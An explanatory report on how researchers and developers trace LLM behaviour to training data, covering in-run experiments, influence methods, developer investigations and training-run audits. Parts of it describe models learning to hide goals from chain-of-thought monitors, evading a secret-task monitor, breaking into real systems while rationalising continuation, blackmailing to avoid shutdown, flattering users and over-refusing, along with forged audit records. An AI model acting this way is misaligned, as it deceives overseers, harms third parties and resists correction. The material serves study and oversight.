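Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced the general findings. In one, the researchers put the answers to test questions into the training data. This inflated the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point when the answers appeared four times and by 19 points when they appeared 144 times. In another, the model learned to reveal its prompt in response to a particular trigger text.

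One of the new experiments used the kind of written decision rule that Marin's runs lacked. Every 1,000 steps, the software measured how well the model knew some invented facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared in the next part of the data. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

The experiment with mathematics problems addresses, on a small scale, the question about mathematics and reasoning. The problems made up only 0.09% of the training data, but the model solved such problems much better than the original OLMo-2-1B, including some that needed more steps than any in its training data. To measure this gain, Bordt and Pawelczyk had to compare two complete runs, because a model's reasoning ability can't be divided into a part that saw the problems and a part that didn't. Ten experiments shared one comparison run, so each required much less compute,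 but they still needed that second run.

The experiments appear to have done little damage to the model, which matters to a developer when the model is expensive. On 10,000 test questions unrelated to the experiments, the modified model scored 55.15% and the original 55.51%.

### When researchers cannot assign the documents

Researchers usually start studying a run after it has ended, when it is too late to randomize any part of it. They can sometimes use comparisons that the run happened to create. Pietro Lesci and colleagues, whose work König and colleagues discuss, did this in two ways.

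To study memorisation, they used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the loss on some documents falls from 3.0 to 2.6 over a period in which the model trains on them. Over the same period, it falls from 3.1 to 2.9 on documents that the model has not seen. The estimated effect of training on the first group is

(2.6 − 3.0) − (2.9 − 3.1) = −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2

The change in the second group's loss shows how much the model improved in general, and subtracting it removes that improvement from the estimate. The groups can start with different losses, but the estimate is correct only if both losses would have changed by the same amount without training on the first group. If the first group was easier to learn anyway, the estimate would be too large.

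In the other study, Lesci and colleagues used the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write. A frequent word piece usually gets its own token, while the software builds a rare one from smaller tokens. A vocabulary might contain the 32,000 highest-ranked pieces, so number 32,000 gets a token and number 32,001 does not. Pieces this close to the cutoff are almost equally common, so comparing them shows how having a token affects the model's predictions. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures the effect near the cutoff, and the effect may be different for very common words.

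### Interference between documents

All these designs assume that training on one document does not affect the result for another. This assumption is doubtful for a neural network because every document changes the same weights. König and colleagues call such effects interference and write that they have received little discussion.

Suppose a researcher randomly includes half of a collection of mathematics documents in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the included half by 0.5. It also lowers the loss on the excluded half by 0.4, because the model has become better at mathematics in general. The difference of 0.1 is a reasonable measure of how much the model remembers about particular documents, but it leaves out most of the improvement that came from training on mathematics.

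Interference can also make an excluded document look as if it had been in the training data. In another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of texts word for word, although its training data contained none of them in exactly that form.

Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interference between their ten experiments before the main run. They trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B for a few steps on data from one experiment and measured the outcomes of all the others. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with all ten together, and found no significant effects between them. The same method did detect interference between standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

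This is encouraging, but the test was short and used one checkpoint, so it could have missed effects that build up over a whole run. The researchers advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours or when an experiment changes a large part of the data.

### Calculating the effect of training data

Training-data attribution tries to work out how a model would have behaved with different data, without training it again. Imagine that every training example i has a weight wᵢ that multiplies its contribution to the loss. (These weights are separate from the numbers inside the model.) In normal training every wᵢ is 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. An influence function gives the rate at which some outcome f, such as the loss on a test question, changes as wᵢ moves slightly away from 1. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is then

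change in f ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ

where the sum runs over the removed examples. The method estimates the effect of a tiny change and assumes that complete removal has a proportionally larger effect.

The classical way to calculate ∂f/∂wᵢ uses only the finished model. It combines the example's gradient with the curvature of the loss around the final parameters, and it assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. This works well for a simple model whose loss is shaped like a bowl. The assumption fails for a large neural network, because its loss has many valleys and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the bottom of any of them.

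*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that earlier work found practical influence calculations can measure something other than the effect of retraining without an example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the classical method also ignores when the model saw the example, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers have still applied approximate versions of the method to a model with 52 billion weights.

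### One model or the average model

Part of the difficulty is the variation between seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate it from a method's own mistakes by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f̂ is the predicted outcome, f is the outcome after retraining, and E is the average over training runs. A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between runs of the same recipe, which no method that looks only at the data can reduce.

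MAGIC removes the second part by fixing the starting weights, the data order and every other source of chance. It then predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different data. To do this, the software works backwards through the whole training run, calculating how each step passed on the effect of each example. Storing the model at every step would take too much memory, so the software rebuilds the missing states by replaying the run from saved checkpoints, as *GUILD* (2026) describes. A developer that kept too few checkpoints, or whose software cannot replay the run faithfully, could not use the method in this form.

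The method worked well in small tests. Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the models and compared their losses with the method's predictions. For a small image network, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best of the older methods they tested. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing. The older methods were built to predict the average over many runs, so predicting a single model is a harder test for them.

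Removing all the mathematics from a frontier model's data would be a much larger change than removing a random 1%, and MAGIC's predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects, and many standard training set-ups are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often avoid this problem by training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the calculation from there. This workaround fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small networks quickly become less sensitive to disturbances, but it leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

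MAGIC is also expensive. In practice, it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each outcome needs a separate calculation. For a run as expensive as Grok 4's, that would cost about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. A developer that only wanted to know the effect of the mathematics data could train a second model without it for a third of that or less, and would get an actual result instead of a prediction. MAGIC becomes worthwhile when a researcher wants to compare thousands of possible removals, because one calculation covers them all.

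Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to study many outcomes. One backward calculation can handle any weighted combination of outcomes, such as the average loss over an entire test, and they use a limited number of these combinations to estimate the effects on each test question. They tested the method on an image network and on a language model with 92 million weights.

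*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) examines how removing a training example changes the range of models that a recipe might produce across repeated runs. In one small experiment, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions of separately trained models vary much more. A developer could use such information to choose data that make a recipe's results more predictable.

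They also give influence functions a better justification by proving that, under certain assumptions, the exact calculation through a long training run approaches the classical formula even when the loss has many valleys. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Some researchers had rejected influence functions because they failed to predict the effect of retraining a model without one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the results of this test are mostly noise. If the effect of one example is a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting it reliably in an ordinary experiment would take roughly 160,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

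For the mathematics question, the distributional approach estimates the recipe effect, while MAGIC predicts the effect on one model. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would also give the recipe effect, but the prediction for one model cannot be recovered from that average.

Both approaches assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* considers systems where this is false because what they learn affects the data they receive later. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so removing one example can change the answers it later learns from. The same can happen when engineers choose new data in response to test scores.

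### Matching the design to the question

Each of these designs suits a different kind of question. For each design, the table lists one use and the assumption most likely to fail.

| Design | A question it can answer | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy models | What loss will a larger model reach with the same recipe? | The trend continues at full size |
| Fine-tuning and late branches | What does more mathematics do to this existing model? | Late training has the same effect as early training |
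| Comparing existing models | Do models with more mathematics data tend to reason better? | The models do not differ in other ways that matter |
| Experiments inside one run | How much does this model remember of documents it saw once? | Training on one document does not affect the others |
| MAGIC | Which small set of examples most affected this answer? | Removing data has a small, regular effect |

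Researchers can study memorisation within a single run by including one document, leaving out another, and measuring the model's memory of each. They can study planted facts and trigger texts in much the same way. Reasoning is harder to study like this because it is an ability of the whole model, so researchers can identify the mathematics data but can't measure reasoning separately for each document.

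A disposition such as flattering users is even harder to trace. Flattery may come from small influences spread over millions of examples, and from post-training rewards that do not correspond to any document. It can affect nearly every conversation, which leaves no unaffected part of the model for comparison. Small models might not flatter in the same way, and models from other companies differ in too many other respects. Researchers could plant a narrow kind of flattery, linked to a particular trigger, and measure it within one run. That would show that training data can produce flattery, but not where an existing model's flattery came from.

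## How developers have explained unwanted behaviour in their models

A developer investigating its own model can read the training data, recompute the rewards and restart training from saved checkpoints, which outside researchers usually cannot do. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published explanations for several unwanted behaviours in models they had already released. Most are plausible, but few rest on a comparison of training with and without the suspected cause.

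### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to use more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" became 175% more common in its answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The pattern grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated the cause.

One clue came from ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing "Nerdy" added an instruction telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities.

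The concentration is weak evidence about training, though, because the same model could give both kinds of response, and the instruction and the people asking differed. An instruction to be playful might lead a model to mention goblins even if no reward had pushed it towards them. People who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more often about fantasy games.

In reinforcement learning, software scores many of a model's attempts at the same task. OpenAI next used its coding agent, Codex, to compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave the attempts with creature words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the reward had no connection to the words, the figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size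 of the difference in scores.

The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, with goblins as a by-product. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the text again. But the distinction hardly matters for explaining how the habit grew, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a highly scored attempt. In a simplified model, each training step multiplies an attempt's probability by a factor that rises with its reward. The share p of attempts that mention goblins then changes by

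Δp ≈ ε p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where ε is the size of the update, R₁ is the average reward for attempts that mention goblins, and R₀ is the average for the others. The share grows whenever R₁ is larger than R₀, whatever the reason for the gap. What counts is the total reward, however, and OpenAI's audit shows the gap for only one of several rewards.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but the model also mentioned goblins without that instruction. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instruction, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's ordinary answers. The parallel rise is consistent with that explanation, but also with a common cause that affected all the answers, such as another reward or a set of example answers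 with many mentions of goblins.

OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins in the data that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. The company suggests a loop in which the reward made goblins more common, some of the resulting answers became training examples, and the next model learned the habit from them. If so, the examples might by then have kept the habit going without the reward.

A graph in the post shows mentions of the creatures falling in mid-March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT. The withdrawal changed the model's instructions but not its weights. If ordinary responses replaced the Nerdy ones, mentions would fall by about 66% however the model had acquired the habit, so the fall is weak evidence for the post's explanation. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

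For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. If a later model mentioned goblins less often, it would be unclear which change had helped, because the filter would probably reduce the mentions whatever their cause. The post does not report any retraining with only the reward removed.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran that kind of control on models with one to two billion weights. They tested whether a judge's hidden preference can reach a model that receives only scores from the judge. The model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge made to prefer one animal scored them. A second run used the same starting weights and prompts, but its judge preferred another animal. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the two models' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges'.

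In two of the set-ups, they then split the two judges' scores into a shared part and a part that differed, and trained again with only the shared part. The transfer disappeared. Both models had also drifted for reasons unrelated to either animal, and this drift varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect, so someone who watched one whole run could not have told the drift from the effect.

OpenAI could use the same design to test how the Nerdy reward affected the goblin habit, by training two copies of one checkpoint, one with the reward and one without. Based on the published evidence, the reward probably contributed to the habit, but that evidence doesn't show how common goblins would have been without it.

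### Chains of thought that a grader could read

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers search it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. This works only while the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. If training lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from graders, the models that score attempts during reinforcement learning.

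In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the chains of thought during some of the training of several recent models. It had built software to detect this mistake and found it in past runs. OpenAI wanted to show that the mistake had probably done little damage, whereas with goblins it had to explain an effect that everyone could see. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published a response, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

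According to Redwood Research, OpenAI first compared the rewards from a grader that could read the chain of thought with those from one that could not. The two graders agreed about as often as two graders that both could not read it but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to someone monitoring it. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected parts of training.

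OpenAI also reran the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the monitorability score did not change. The comparison makes sense only if the second run hid the chains of thought from the grader. If it did, the comparison is the most direct evidence in the disclosure. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version built for longer reasoning.

Even for GPT-5.4 Instant, a single rerun can reveal an effect only if it is larger than the difference that usually arises by chance between two runs of the same recipe. The result also applies only to what the monitorability score measures.

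The reviewer considers this moderately strong evidence that the mistake had no large, easily measured effect, but gives an example of serious damage that all of these checks would have missed. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those attempts. The model could learn during training to leave such goals out of its reasoning, while the rest of its reasoning and the monitorability score stayed the same.

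The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, so the share of attempts with a lowered reward would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.000015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 15 in every million. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Another possibility is that the grader mostly ignores the chain of thought, but that seeing it changes the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. The comparison of graders could not rule this out, because two graders without access to the chain of thought might easily disagree in 3% of cases just because their instructions differ. The reviewer thinks that dangerous damage of this kind would probably have shown up in the monitorability score.

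### Why the size of the training matters

Whether such weak pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was. The reviewer assumes that pressure adds up in proportion. If σ_c is the standard deviation of the chain of thought's effect on the reward, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward as a whole, training on N attempts should change the reasoning about as much as

N × σ_c / σ_R

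attempts in which the reward depended on nothing else. With a ratio of one in 10,000, ten million attempts would count as 1,000, and ten billion would count as a million. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this rule but acknowledges that frontier developers probably know much more about it.

OpenAI does not publish N, because the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. The reviewer calls this the most important fact missing from the post, because the training may have been so large that even the tiny affected share exceeded almost any published experiment on how reinforcement learning damages monitorability. That argument relies on an error in the review that makes the affected share ten times too large. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 150 million tokens would be affected in the scenario about gaining power and 1.5 billion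 in the scenario where the score changes in 1% of cases.

OpenAI tried to answer the question of scale by deliberately grading chains of thought in experiments. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the grading did not change the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer finds this compelling for those properties. But training may change some aspects of reasoning much faster than others, and the experiments did not test whether a model stops mentioning a rare bad intention. OpenAI could repeat the experiments and measure this.

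Overall, the reviewer judges that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% figure should not be read as the chance that the models are fine. It is one person's judgement, not the result of a calculation. The reviewer also guesses that there is about a 3% chance that the grading made the models hide goals of gaining power or other worrying thoughts.

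According to the review, OpenAI's post looks very reasonable to readers who assume that the undisclosed facts support it, but is "absolutely not convincing" to those who suspect the company of choosing its evidence selectively. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing the post.

### Anthropic's 8%

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in a larger share of its training. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the software that computes rewards read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

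A share of 8% is more than five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but the effect was not necessarily five times as large. If the reward software only checked whether the final answer was correct, reading the reasoning made no difference to the score. Anthropic says the software that could read the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which judge the quality of whole responses and so could have been influenced by it.

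Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that the error may have made the model better at hidden reasoning or keeping secrets. In a test where models had to carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when its chain of thought was long, while earlier models almost never succeeded. This increase cannot be attributed to the error, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been trained with the same error.

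A reader who commented on Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* wondered whether the model controls its reasoning differently in the three affected areas than in ordinary programming. Because the exposure was limited to those areas, Anthropic could compare the change between early and late checkpoints in both kinds of task. But if the model carried the habit over from one kind of task to the other, as OpenAI believes happened with goblins, the comparison would underestimate the effect.

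Finding out whether a reward depends on the chain of thought is much easier. Redwood Research suggests taking a sample of attempts, changing only the reasoning and computing the reward again. Reading 100 random examples of what the reward software received would probably also have exposed the error. It affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that such a sample would include none of them is about 0.02%. An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, and a sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

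Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that training made Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mostly through mechanisms other than these accidents. He thinks Claude does not distinguish strongly between its private reasoning and visible answers, so rewarding good answers can also change the reasoning. The models may also have learned to leave things out by imitating earlier models. Redwood Research also describes both mechanisms in its review of OpenAI's disclosure. A rerun that removed only the grading error would leave both in place, so it could measure the error's effect but would not show that the model's reasoning is trustworthy.

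### Two branches of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic has since compared two branches of a frontier model. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

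In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on their chains of thought, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the record of the incident and varied the evidence available to it. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue with the task, and regrets making such strong claims about the model's beliefs.

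A developer can run a finished model thousands of times, so it can test what triggers a behaviour much more easily than where the behaviour came from. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause. Software flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. Anthropic took the lack of an increase as a sign that its training tasks did not directly encourage the behaviour. This is weak evidence, because some tasks might have rewarded biased reasoning while others suppressed it more strongly.

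One possible cause was training that Anthropic had left out. It had built tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Anthropic was unsure of the quality of the early tasks, and weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that version.

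Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The original comparison cannot show this, because the released version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary questions, and these alone might have taught the model to continue when it should have asked. A difference within the normal variation between runs may also be real even though the developer failed to detect it.

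Anthropic followed up with a better experiment, in which it returned to a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a branch with a wider range of alignment tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new branch 2.8.

Both branches had the same pretraining and first half of reinforcement learning, so these cannot explain the gap between them. The comparison supports the claim that more alignment tasks would have reduced biased reasoning in this model. However, the assessment describes only one branch of each kind, and repeating the test scenarios does not measure how much two training runs would differ by chance. The comparison also does not explain where the bias came from, since it was already strong at the checkpoint where the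 branches separated.

### Reproducing a problem in smaller models

Anthropic had earlier used cheaper experiments to explain a different failure. In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded this behaviour by accident. Training for other skills, such as programming, might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about villainous AI.

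The researchers favour the third explanation. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations, while the test required it to act on its own using software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. When the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, it misbehaved less, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on the largest such dataset, which also included documents about Claude's principles, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

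These experiments compare training with and without one ingredient, which OpenAI never did in its goblin investigation. But they test a remedy, which doesn't show what caused the blackmail, because good stories could reduce it wherever the tendency came from.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers note that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But those runs used a smaller, Haiku-class model and only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training for programming and other skills had made Claude 4's behaviour worse. A more direct test would be to train one model with the suspected tasks and another without them. Kutasov and colleagues say such tests are now part of Anthropic's standard process.

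### Ranking the evidence

The table puts the kinds of evidence in these cases in order, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the developer compares | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Settings where the behaviour is common and where it is rare | Goblins with and without the Nerdy personality | The settings differ in other ways |
| Dose and response | The behaviour after more and less of the suspected cause | Goblins as training continued | Something else increased at the same time |
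| Reward comparison | Rewards for attempts with and without the behaviour | The Nerdy reward and creature words | Other rewards outweighed this one |
| Small-scale reproduction | Smaller models trained with and without one ingredient | Blackmail and stories about good AI | The large model learned the behaviour differently |
| Rerun or branch | The same large model trained with and without one ingredient | GPT-5.4 Instant and Claude Mythos 5 | The two runs differ by chance |

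The order depends on how well a developer carries out each comparison. A dose-response comparison is weak when the developer only observes a run, because many things change as training continues. It is much stronger when the developer sets the doses, as OpenAI did when it deliberately varied how many chains of thought it graded.

Reward comparisons and small-scale reproductions are hard to rank because they provide different evidence. A reward comparison shows that the real training pushed the model towards the behaviour, but not how much the model changed as a result. A reproduction measures a change, but in a different model, so the result may not apply to the original. The two together are far more convincing than either alone. OpenAI has a reward comparison for goblins, and training a small model with the Nerdy reward would add a reproduction.

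A rerun can also be less informative than a cheaper test if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant would not detect that a model had stopped mentioning rare bad intentions. Researchers could detect this with a small experiment in which they planted such an intention and graded the model's reasoning.

### Whether a fix needs an explanation

Developers can reply that they have a product to repair, and that a fix can work even if nobody has proved what caused the fault. The best example in their favour is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

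OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback from users, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). According to a fuller account published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they might have contributed to the flattery. The account reports no test in which OpenAI removed the changes one at a time.

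The rollback worked without such a test because it removed every possible cause at once. It also supports a limited causal claim, that something in the update made the model more flattering. Identifying which part was responsible would have taken more work. In a hypothetical case, 10% of answers are flattering before the update, 11% with any one of three changes alone, and 40% with all three. Testing each change separately would miss most of the increase. To test every combination, a developer would have to train 2³ = 8 versions, counting the original.

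Restoring the old model also discarded the update's improvements. An explanation of the unwanted behaviour would help OpenAI decide what to put into the next update.

A fix is harder to judge when the test covers only a small part of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop blackmail by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 test-like scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of simulated situations, and it mainly made the test less useful for judging whether the model was safe.

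A much smaller dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement even though it looked nothing like the test. The model trained on it also did better in the broader assessment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, unlike the later models, had trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, a difference that their blackmail scores would not show.

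Developers can count how often a model mentions goblins, but they may not be able to tell whether a fix to its chain of thought has worked. A model with no bad intentions can write the same reasoning as one that has learned not to mention them. Hiding the reasoning from the grader prevents further damage, but does not show whether earlier training caused any or whether newer models have inherited it by imitating older ones.

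According to its *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic adds training data to fix straightforward faults, such as refusing too often. For subtler ones, it makes a change only when it is confident that it understands the cause. When Claude refused too many requests about AI safety research, for instance, Anthropic showed that certain features of writing style were triggering the refusals. It traced the problem to an imbalance between two sets of training data, which it corrected without training on any safety research requests. It has deliberately left some other issues alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not done the analysis.

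Developers cannot always explain why a newer model behaves better. In simulations based on the 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had not closely tracked biased reasoning while training the two newer models, and it only tentatively suggests that better training tasks caused the improvement. It had dropped some of those tasks from Mythos 5's training because their benefit seemed too small to measure. A developer that does not know which changes made a model safer could remove one of them for the same reason.

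## What an outside auditor can verify about a training run

OpenAI and Anthropic based their explanations of unwanted behaviour on records that outsiders could not inspect. When Anthropic reported that reward software had been able to read the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes, readers had to take the figure on trust. An auditor, such as a regulator or independent institute, would want to check it. The auditor might ask whether the developer trained the model as declared, whether the declaration leaves anything out, or why the model behaves as it does, and each question needs different evidence.

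A developer might declare that its training data included 200 billion tokens of mathematics. An auditor could confirm that the model trained on all of them and still miss a file of questions copied from a reasoning test. Even a complete list of the training data would not show how much the mathematics contributed to the model's score on that test.

### Replaying part of a run

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a way of checking training records to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which they call proof of training data. The developer must convince an auditor that particular data produced the weights, and the check should work even against a cheat who spends more on the forgery than the original run cost.

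In both schemes, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings and the saved checkpoints. The auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints, trains the model from the first checkpoint on the data listed for that segment, and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.

Replaying every segment would mean repeating the whole run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. An auditor can instead check a random sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

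P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 randomly chosen checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. If the run has 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training, which would cost about $15 million for a run as expensive as Grok 4's. Cutting the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce that to $1.5 million, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

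Sampling is much less likely to catch false segments when there are few of them. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of catching one, and the auditor needs 3,000 for a 95% chance. A share this small can still affect the model. The mathematics problems that improved Bordt and Pawelczyk's model made up only 0.09% of its training tokens.

The developer must also be unable to change the records after learning which segments the auditor has chosen. Before the auditor chooses, the developer can commit to the records by sending a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of a file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the files, so the developer can send them long before it hands over any data.

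A training transcript has to describe what happened, including mistakes. For example, Marin's engineers accidentally left a safeguard off for a few thousand steps. An auditor who replayed those steps with the safeguard on would get different weights and might suspect fraud.

### How much difference to accept

Because chips can round differently, an honest replay may not give exactly the developer's weights. Choi and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

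error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result. The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. A segment passes if the error is smaller than a tolerance ε.

In an invented example, the weights move 10 units during a segment, and honest replays end up to 0.5 units apart. The error can reach 5% without cheating, so the auditor sets the tolerance, ε, at 6%. A developer can then report any final checkpoint within about 0.6 units of the auditor's, including some that honest training would never have produced. The next segment starts from the reported checkpoint and has its own tolerance, so small deviations could add up over a long run. A smaller ε would limit these deviations, but some honest developers would fail the check, and a developer whose chip had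 silently corrupted a few numbers might fail too.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that several teams found that protocols that compare weights in this way can accept forged records.

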